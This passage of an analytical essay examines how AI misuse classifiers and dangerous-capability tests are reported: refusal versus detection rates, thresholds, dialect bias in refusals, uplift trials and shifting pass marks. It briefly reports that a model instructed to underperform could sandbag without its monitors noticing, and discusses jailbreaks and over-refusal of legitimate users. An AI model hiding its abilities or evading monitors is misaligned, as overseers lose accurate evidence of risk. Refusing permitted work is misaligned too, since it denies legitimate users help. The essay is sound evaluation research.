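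The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weak. By the author's calculation, it would have had so few vulnerabilities about 15% of the time even if it were no better than the rebuilt 2025 design. With one vulnerability against five, it can't be distinguished from the two-stage version. The attacks also targeted different models, and some of the questions and rewards changed. Outside the paid programme, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

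Even so, the reporting is better than in 2025. The final system's refusal rate and attack results are for the same design, and getting those results did not require refusing 44% of users.

Comparable figures from other laboratories are hard to find. OpenAI also filters in two stages, and the first stage checks whether the content is about biology. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published both a refusal rate and a detection rate for the same filter.

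Anthropic's figures for its newer models are less complete than those in its papers. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards were "tuned conservatively" and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This rate can't be compared with 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain hundreds of queries and these safeguards also cover cyberattacks.

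The setting also depends on the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only approved users get the version with looser safeguards. Anyone who claims that "the model" is safe therefore has to specify which product they mean.

Operating figures also cover only the traffic that passes through a filter. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, so no threshold would have stopped misuse in those exchanges.

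### How the reported threshold can flatter a filter

A company can quote a filter's detection rate at one setting and its refusal rate at another. The summary of the 2025 paper comes close to this, because it mentions the 3,000 hours of attacks and the 0.38% increase in refusals within a few lines, though the two figures come from different systems. The prototype that withstood the attacks refused nearly half of all traffic, and the improved CBRN filter, the closest usable equivalent, refused 1.74%. A hasty reader would assume both figures described one filter, but the paper discloses the difference. Its summary calls one system "early" and the other "enhanced", and the main text gives all three refusal rates.

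It would also be a mistake to read the 5% and 99% figures for Fable 5 as describing one setting of its filter. The figure of 5% of sessions dates from the June launch. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The 99% applies only to that technique.

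Reporting the area under the ROC curve can also make a filter look better than it is, because the area averages performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. A misuse filter needs a false positive rate of around 0.1% or less, and that part of the curve contributes at most 0.001 to an area whose maximum is 1.

| | Detection at 0.1% false positives | Detection at 2% false positives | Area under the curve |
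|---|---|---|---|
| Filter X | 95% | 95.1% | 0.975 |
| Filter Y | 10% | 99% | 0.986 |

The curves are straight lines between these points and the corners. Filter Y has the larger area under its curve, but at a usable threshold it misses nine harmful requests in ten. There seems to be no published case of a laboratory hiding a weak misuse filter this way. Both Anthropic papers avoid the problem by reporting performance at fixed false positive limits.

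The third danger is tuning a filter on the same data later used to evaluate it, as in the depression studies. The 2025 thresholds maximised detection on the jailbreak dataset, and it is unclear from the description of that search whether it excluded the 5,681 held-out attempts. Any resulting error is probably small, because there were only two thresholds to choose. But all the attempts target the same ten questions and recombine a limited set of techniques, so they provide less evidence than 5,681 unrelated attacks would.

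Cunningham and colleagues disclose a clearer example. When they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose each pair's weight to minimise successful attacks "on the test set". This was a weight rather than a threshold, and tuning it gained them little for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. They then had people mount new attacks on the final system, which is the right remedy.

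### Who gets refused by mistake

A low average refusal rate can hide a higher one for people who work near the forbidden topic. The chemical weapons filter of 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filter therefore probably refused chemists' harmless questions more often than the average suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

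False flags therefore tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. A company might reasonably treat repeated flags on one account as better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but a chemist doing legitimate work would also be flagged repeatedly.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's filter blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. It did this by rewriting the classifier's constitution, so changing what counts as forbidden can matter as much as changing the threshold. Virology and toxicology remain restricted. The cut helps honest users, but only detection rates from before and after the change could show whether it also let more misuse through.

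Models also refuse some requests without a separate filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on biological sequences and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Counting those refusals as detections makes the detection rate roughly ten times as high as leaving them out. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publication states whether refusals count as detections.

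Most of the evidence on dialect comes from systems other than misuse filters. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots the false positive rate of a toxic language detector against its threshold. The rate was higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, where such a detector flags everything or nothing.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. After training meant to make it fairer, it refused 5.46% and 2.85%, respectively. The gap shrank slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6, while the ratio between the rates rose from 1.1 to 1.9, consistent with Scanlan's pattern. Many of these refusals may have been correct, since the model typically objected to judging or profiling people.

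In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), stating a user's race outright had a larger effect than dialect. Google's Gemma-3 model evaded 28.6% of requests when the user's profile identified them as Black and 20.0% when it identified them as white. When only the dialect differed, it evaded 5.3% of requests in African American English and 4.3% in the other dialect. By the author's calculation, the difference by stated race is far too large to be chance and the difference by dialect is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14), though the data are also compatible with a rate 1.5 times as high for African American English. Almost all of these responses were polite evasions, so an audit that counted only explicit refusals would have found 38 in the whole study and missed the disparity.

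*AfriGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers in ten African languages and found lower F1 scores than in English. The F1 score combines false alarms with misses, so speakers of these languages may get more wrongful refusals, weaker protection or both.

None of this measures a deployed misuse filter's false refusals by dialect or language at a stated threshold, and no laboratory seems to have published such a breakdown. If the false positive rate is 0.05%, showing that two groups' rates are within a factor of two would take about 72,000 harmless requests from each group, by the formula for equivalence tests. That would be a very large trial for a police force but a small amount of traffic for an AI company, although the company would have to identify the dialects.

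### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

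The quoted passage leaves that standard undefined, with no required detection rate, limit on refusals or test that the classifiers must pass. There may be good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but disclosing a maximum refusal rate would hardly help them.

A required detection rate would be of little use by itself, because Anthropic could reach almost any figure by lowering the threshold and refusing more people, as it did with the 2025 prototype. A useful standard would set a detection rate and a refusal rate for the same version of the filter, and specify the traffic and attacks used to measure them. Amodei's wording suggests that the company wants better classifiers rather than a different threshold. That fix is more expensive but probably more durable.

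Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to the filters, the evaluators could check both rates and give outsiders some assurance without publishing anything an attacker could use. Until someone checks them, Anthropic alone decides when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause.

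## Pass marks and null results in dangerous-capability tests of AI models

The more dangerous a model is, the better its misuse filter has to be. AI companies test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, and one that scores low can be released with weaker safeguards. As with fairness tests, the main question about a low score is whether there was no problem to find or the test was unlikely to find one.

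### How a laboratory decides that a model is below a danger level

A company first describes a danger level in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology. A model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can do all the engineering unaided. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two similar levels, CB-1 for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training and CB-2 for one that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

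Nobody can test this directly without trying to make a weapon. Companies therefore use proxy tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and set a pass mark for each. Reaching the mark is the bad result, because it suggests that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these marks and scores for the High level:

| Test | Mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
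|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the multiple-choice test, this moves Astra's score from well below the mark to well above it. Astra exceeds three of the four marks, so OpenAI treats it as High.

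Three of the pass marks are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI tested only 12 experts on the unpublished protocols, so the pass mark for that test depends heavily on how the third- and fourth-best experts did that day.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four harder tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the pass mark on all of them, including 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 on one and 0.40 against 0.60 on another. OpenAI acknowledges that three of the marks were difficult to set, and it used a survey of 14 outside experts to set them. It concluded that Astra need not be treated as Critical. But it describes its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, so passing one is much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing one is that the model lacks it.

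Anthropic weighs pass marks alongside expert judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, against a pass mark of 0.80. The model also exceeded the marks on both tests relevant to CB-2. On one of them it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, many of them among the strongest in the field. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2 because expert testers found that it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to present guesses as facts.

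This may well be right, since a model can do well on a short test without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. But if a model can exceed the marks without changing the verdict, the verdict depends on the opinions of a small panel, whose members did not always agree. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about its conclusion, and in June it called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

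The two companies also set different marks on the same test. Both use a set of virology questions on which 36 experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's mark is that average, while OpenAI's is 31%, so a model that scored 25% would have worried one company and not the other. (The latest models score over 55%, so this no longer matters much.)

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pass marks differ more on a protein-prediction task that both companies obtained from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's mark is the score achieved by a simple use of a public protein model. On OpenAI's version of the task, a baseline of that kind scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, which is below OpenAI's mark but would be far above one set in Anthropic's way. OpenAI's version gives the model labelled examples to learn from, which makes the baseline easier to beat, but it is still uncomfortable that the result depends on which of two defensible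 marks is used.

### Trials of people with and without a model

The closest parallel to a fairness test is an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without a model and compares how they do. In both, the convenient result is no significant difference between groups.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the written answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

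OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which makes a reassuring result easier to get, as it does in fairness tests. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, each comparison of 25 people with 25 others needed a p-value below 0.001. By the author's calculation, the trial would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 without the correction, and both are large effects.

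OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that in this field false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives. Yet it summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift", which Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought might be an overstatement. "At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result does not establish. A forum post soon went further, with the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

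*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more demanding trial, held in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI models. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus.

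| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) | 0.025 |

(The intervals for growing cells are the author's calculations.)

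The main result is close to uninformative because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial like this would therefore miss an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% nearly two times in three.

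The other results lean towards some benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data. They conclude that models did not substantially increase completion and gave a modest benefit, which seems fair. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

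A non-significant result from a trial with 36% power should change beliefs only a little. If a regulator initially thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds of success and that they do nothing, the result lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, by the author's calculation.

### Attempts, time and refusals

The settings of a capability test, such as the number of attempts allowed, can matter as much as the threshold of a classifier. On a test of reverse engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on the first try and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, it would have reached 96% within four tries, so it would keep failing most of the problems it failed once. Evaluators therefore have to measure the benefit of extra attempts, because they can't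 infer it from the single-attempt score.

A laboratory that runs several attempts must also decide how to combine their scores. On its sequence-design task, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 eight times, each with a two-hour limit and a budget of a million tokens. To reach the higher pass mark, a model's average score must beat the best human participant. One of the eight attempts beat the best human at prediction, so a rule that counted the best attempt would have put the model over that mark. The best attempt is what matters if somebody can run a model many times and recognise a good answer.

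A time limit can make a test miss an ability. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without human help. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on its own set of 226 challenges and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model solved none of the seven hardest challenges, but by the author's calculation, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. OpenAI's experts had found that the model could break into hardened software. If Irregular's test had been the only one, people could easily have concluded that the model lacked this ability.

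The last setting is the success rate at which a model counts as having a capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

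Both figures come from one curve, on which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. By the author's calculation, the same curve gives a horizon of about two minutes for 95% success and about 52 hours for 20%. A company that wants to replace an employee needs a success rate of around 95%. An attacker who can easily try many times may need only 20%, so a test of dangerous capabilities that requires 80% reliability can seriously understate the danger.

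The 52-hour figure is an extrapolation, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that even between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025, there were only 14 tasks. A success rate measured on 14 tasks has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set, so it would have to design longer tasks to measure stronger models this way.

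### Marks and frameworks that changed as models approached them

Companies also change their tests, sometimes just as models start to do well on them. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology in time for Astra's release, and it gives good reasons. In one test, a variable's name revealed the number of right answers, and the other graded designs by software predictions rather than laboratory measurements. OpenAI began the replacement before it tested Astra, and it reported results on the old tests one last time. Astra scored 0% on one, which had a pass mark of 30%, and 11% on the other, which had a pass mark of 90%. The verdict was the same on the new tests, so the switch did not change the outcome.

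OpenAI is also considering dropping two of the four tests for the High level, because models may already score as high as those tests can measure. Astra exceeded the mark on both. Without them, its result would change from exceeding three marks out of four to exceeding one out of two, which sounds much less alarming even though the model would be the same. A saturated test can't rank new models, but it still shows that they are above the mark, and OpenAI should keep reporting that.

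Anthropic has gone further in AI research, where the danger is that models could automate the work and dramatically speed up progress. After recent models beat the highest human scores on many of its automated tests, Anthropic stopped using those tests to decide whether a model had reached the danger level, and it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It now relies mainly on whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These criteria are closer to the real concern than any benchmark, but they depend on staff impressions and internal measures, many of which Anthropic has redacted, so outsiders can check much less than before. Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, partly because the tests had saturated. METR, an outside group, did its own testing and agreed with Anthropic's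 conclusion.

The biggest change was a new version of the framework itself. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed where that would be dangerous. He reports Anthropic's argument that blindly keeping this commitment while competitors continued would not make the world safer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sided with the company on balance, because it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep in practice.

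GovAI is right that openly backing away from a commitment is better than quietly breaking it. But Mowshowitz's complaint still stands, because a commitment made in advance is meant to bind the company when keeping it becomes difficult. If the company can rewrite it at that point, outsiders should not have relied on it much.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, the month the company released Claude Mythos Preview, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. The dates alone don't show that any model prompted a revision, and a policy for a fast-moving technology has to change. But anyone comparing two verdicts needs to know which version of the policy each was based on.

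Developers can also change their tests while reaching stricter verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated the model as High but not Critical in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model, and in September it rated Astra as Critical. Meanwhile, it had retired two saturated hacking tests and adopted harder ones. "Cannot rule out" is a good standard for a safety decision because the company has to act unless it has evidence that the model is incapable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* had used the same reasoning in biology, applying the High safeguards as a precaution without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

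### Where the comparison with fairness tests breaks down

Most capability tests compare one score with a pass mark, not with a second group's score, so there is often no p-value to misread. The score still has sampling error, so one just under the mark is in effect a null result, even without a significance test. Astra solved 78% of the 41 problems in a test of debugging AI research, which was below OpenAI's mark for High. With so few problems, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%, by the author's calculation.

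Tests of AI models do not include the event that people fear, whereas a facial recognition trial produces the same kind of false alert as use on the street. OpenAI's trial in 2024 graded written answers, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computing tasks. Hong and colleagues came closest, but they supplied the equipment and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real attempt. Their participants also had only eight weeks, often used the models poorly, and worked with models that are now well out of date. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, and a larger sample would not correct any of them.

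Unlike a camera, an AI model could also do badly in a test on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports catching its model doing this unprompted in its tests of dangerous capabilities, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model could hide it.

The costs of error are also far more lopsided. If a company wrongly rates a model as dangerous, customers get unnecessary refusals and the company loses some sales. If it wrongly rates one as safe, people may die. Suppose the second error is 99 times as bad as the first. The cost formula that the insurer used then says to apply the safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. The trial that moved the regulator from 50% to 40% would make no difference to that decision. (In fairness to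 the companies, the safeguards also hold up useful medical research, so the ratio is open to argument.)

Sometimes the worrying result is finding no difference between groups. Anthropic had five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and Anthropic took this as a sign that generalists with a model can largely make up for their lack of expertise. That reading is cautious, but the evidence for it is slight. With only five teams, even the clearest possible result, with both specialist teams ranked above all three generalist teams, would happen by chance one time in ten.

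### What it takes to show that a model is incapable

A laboratory that wants to claim a model gives no dangerous help should test that claim with a one-sided equivalence test, which has to show that the uplift is below a set limit. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the 90% interval for the ratio of success rates reached about 2.2, by the author's rough calculation. The trial therefore gives some evidence against a tripling of novices' success rate but can't rule out a doubling. If models made no difference, a trial would need about 365 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, almost five times as many as took part.

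That would be expensive, so it makes sense to measure outcomes that more people achieve, just as face recognition testers can lower the threshold. Hong and colleagues did this by tracking each step of the work. The choice between a ratio and other measures matters here too. When 55% of people can grow cells without a model, no model could multiply the success rate by more than about 1.8, so ruling out a doubling on that task would prove nothing.

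Researchers can state a trial's statistical power even when the trial is too small to rule anything out. If OpenAI had written in 2024 that its trial would probably miss any improvement smaller than about one standard deviation, few readers would have reported that the trial found no effect.

The laboratory should fix its marks before testing and write down what it will do if the model exceeds them. Sometimes a mark turns out to be unworkable. In the 2025 trial, the researchers cut the required yield for one task to a fifth of the original figure after the work had ended, but before they knew who had used a model, so the change could not favour either result. A company testing its own model can't be blind to who used it, but it can report the result under both the old mark and the new one, as OpenAI did with its retired tests.

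Laboratories should also report the curve that a single score was taken from. For a hacking test, this means giving success rates after one, four and perhaps a hundred attempts, and after an hour, a day and a week. If the curve is still rising at the longest time tested, as it evidently was for the browser attack at 24 hours, the laboratory hasn't found the model's limit and shouldn't report one.

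Finally, a test result applies only to the settings tested. A test of Fable 5.1, for instance, doesn't cover Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Better tools, a larger token budget or a new jailbreak can also give an old model abilities it didn't show before release. The company should then repeat the test, even though it hasn't trained a new model.
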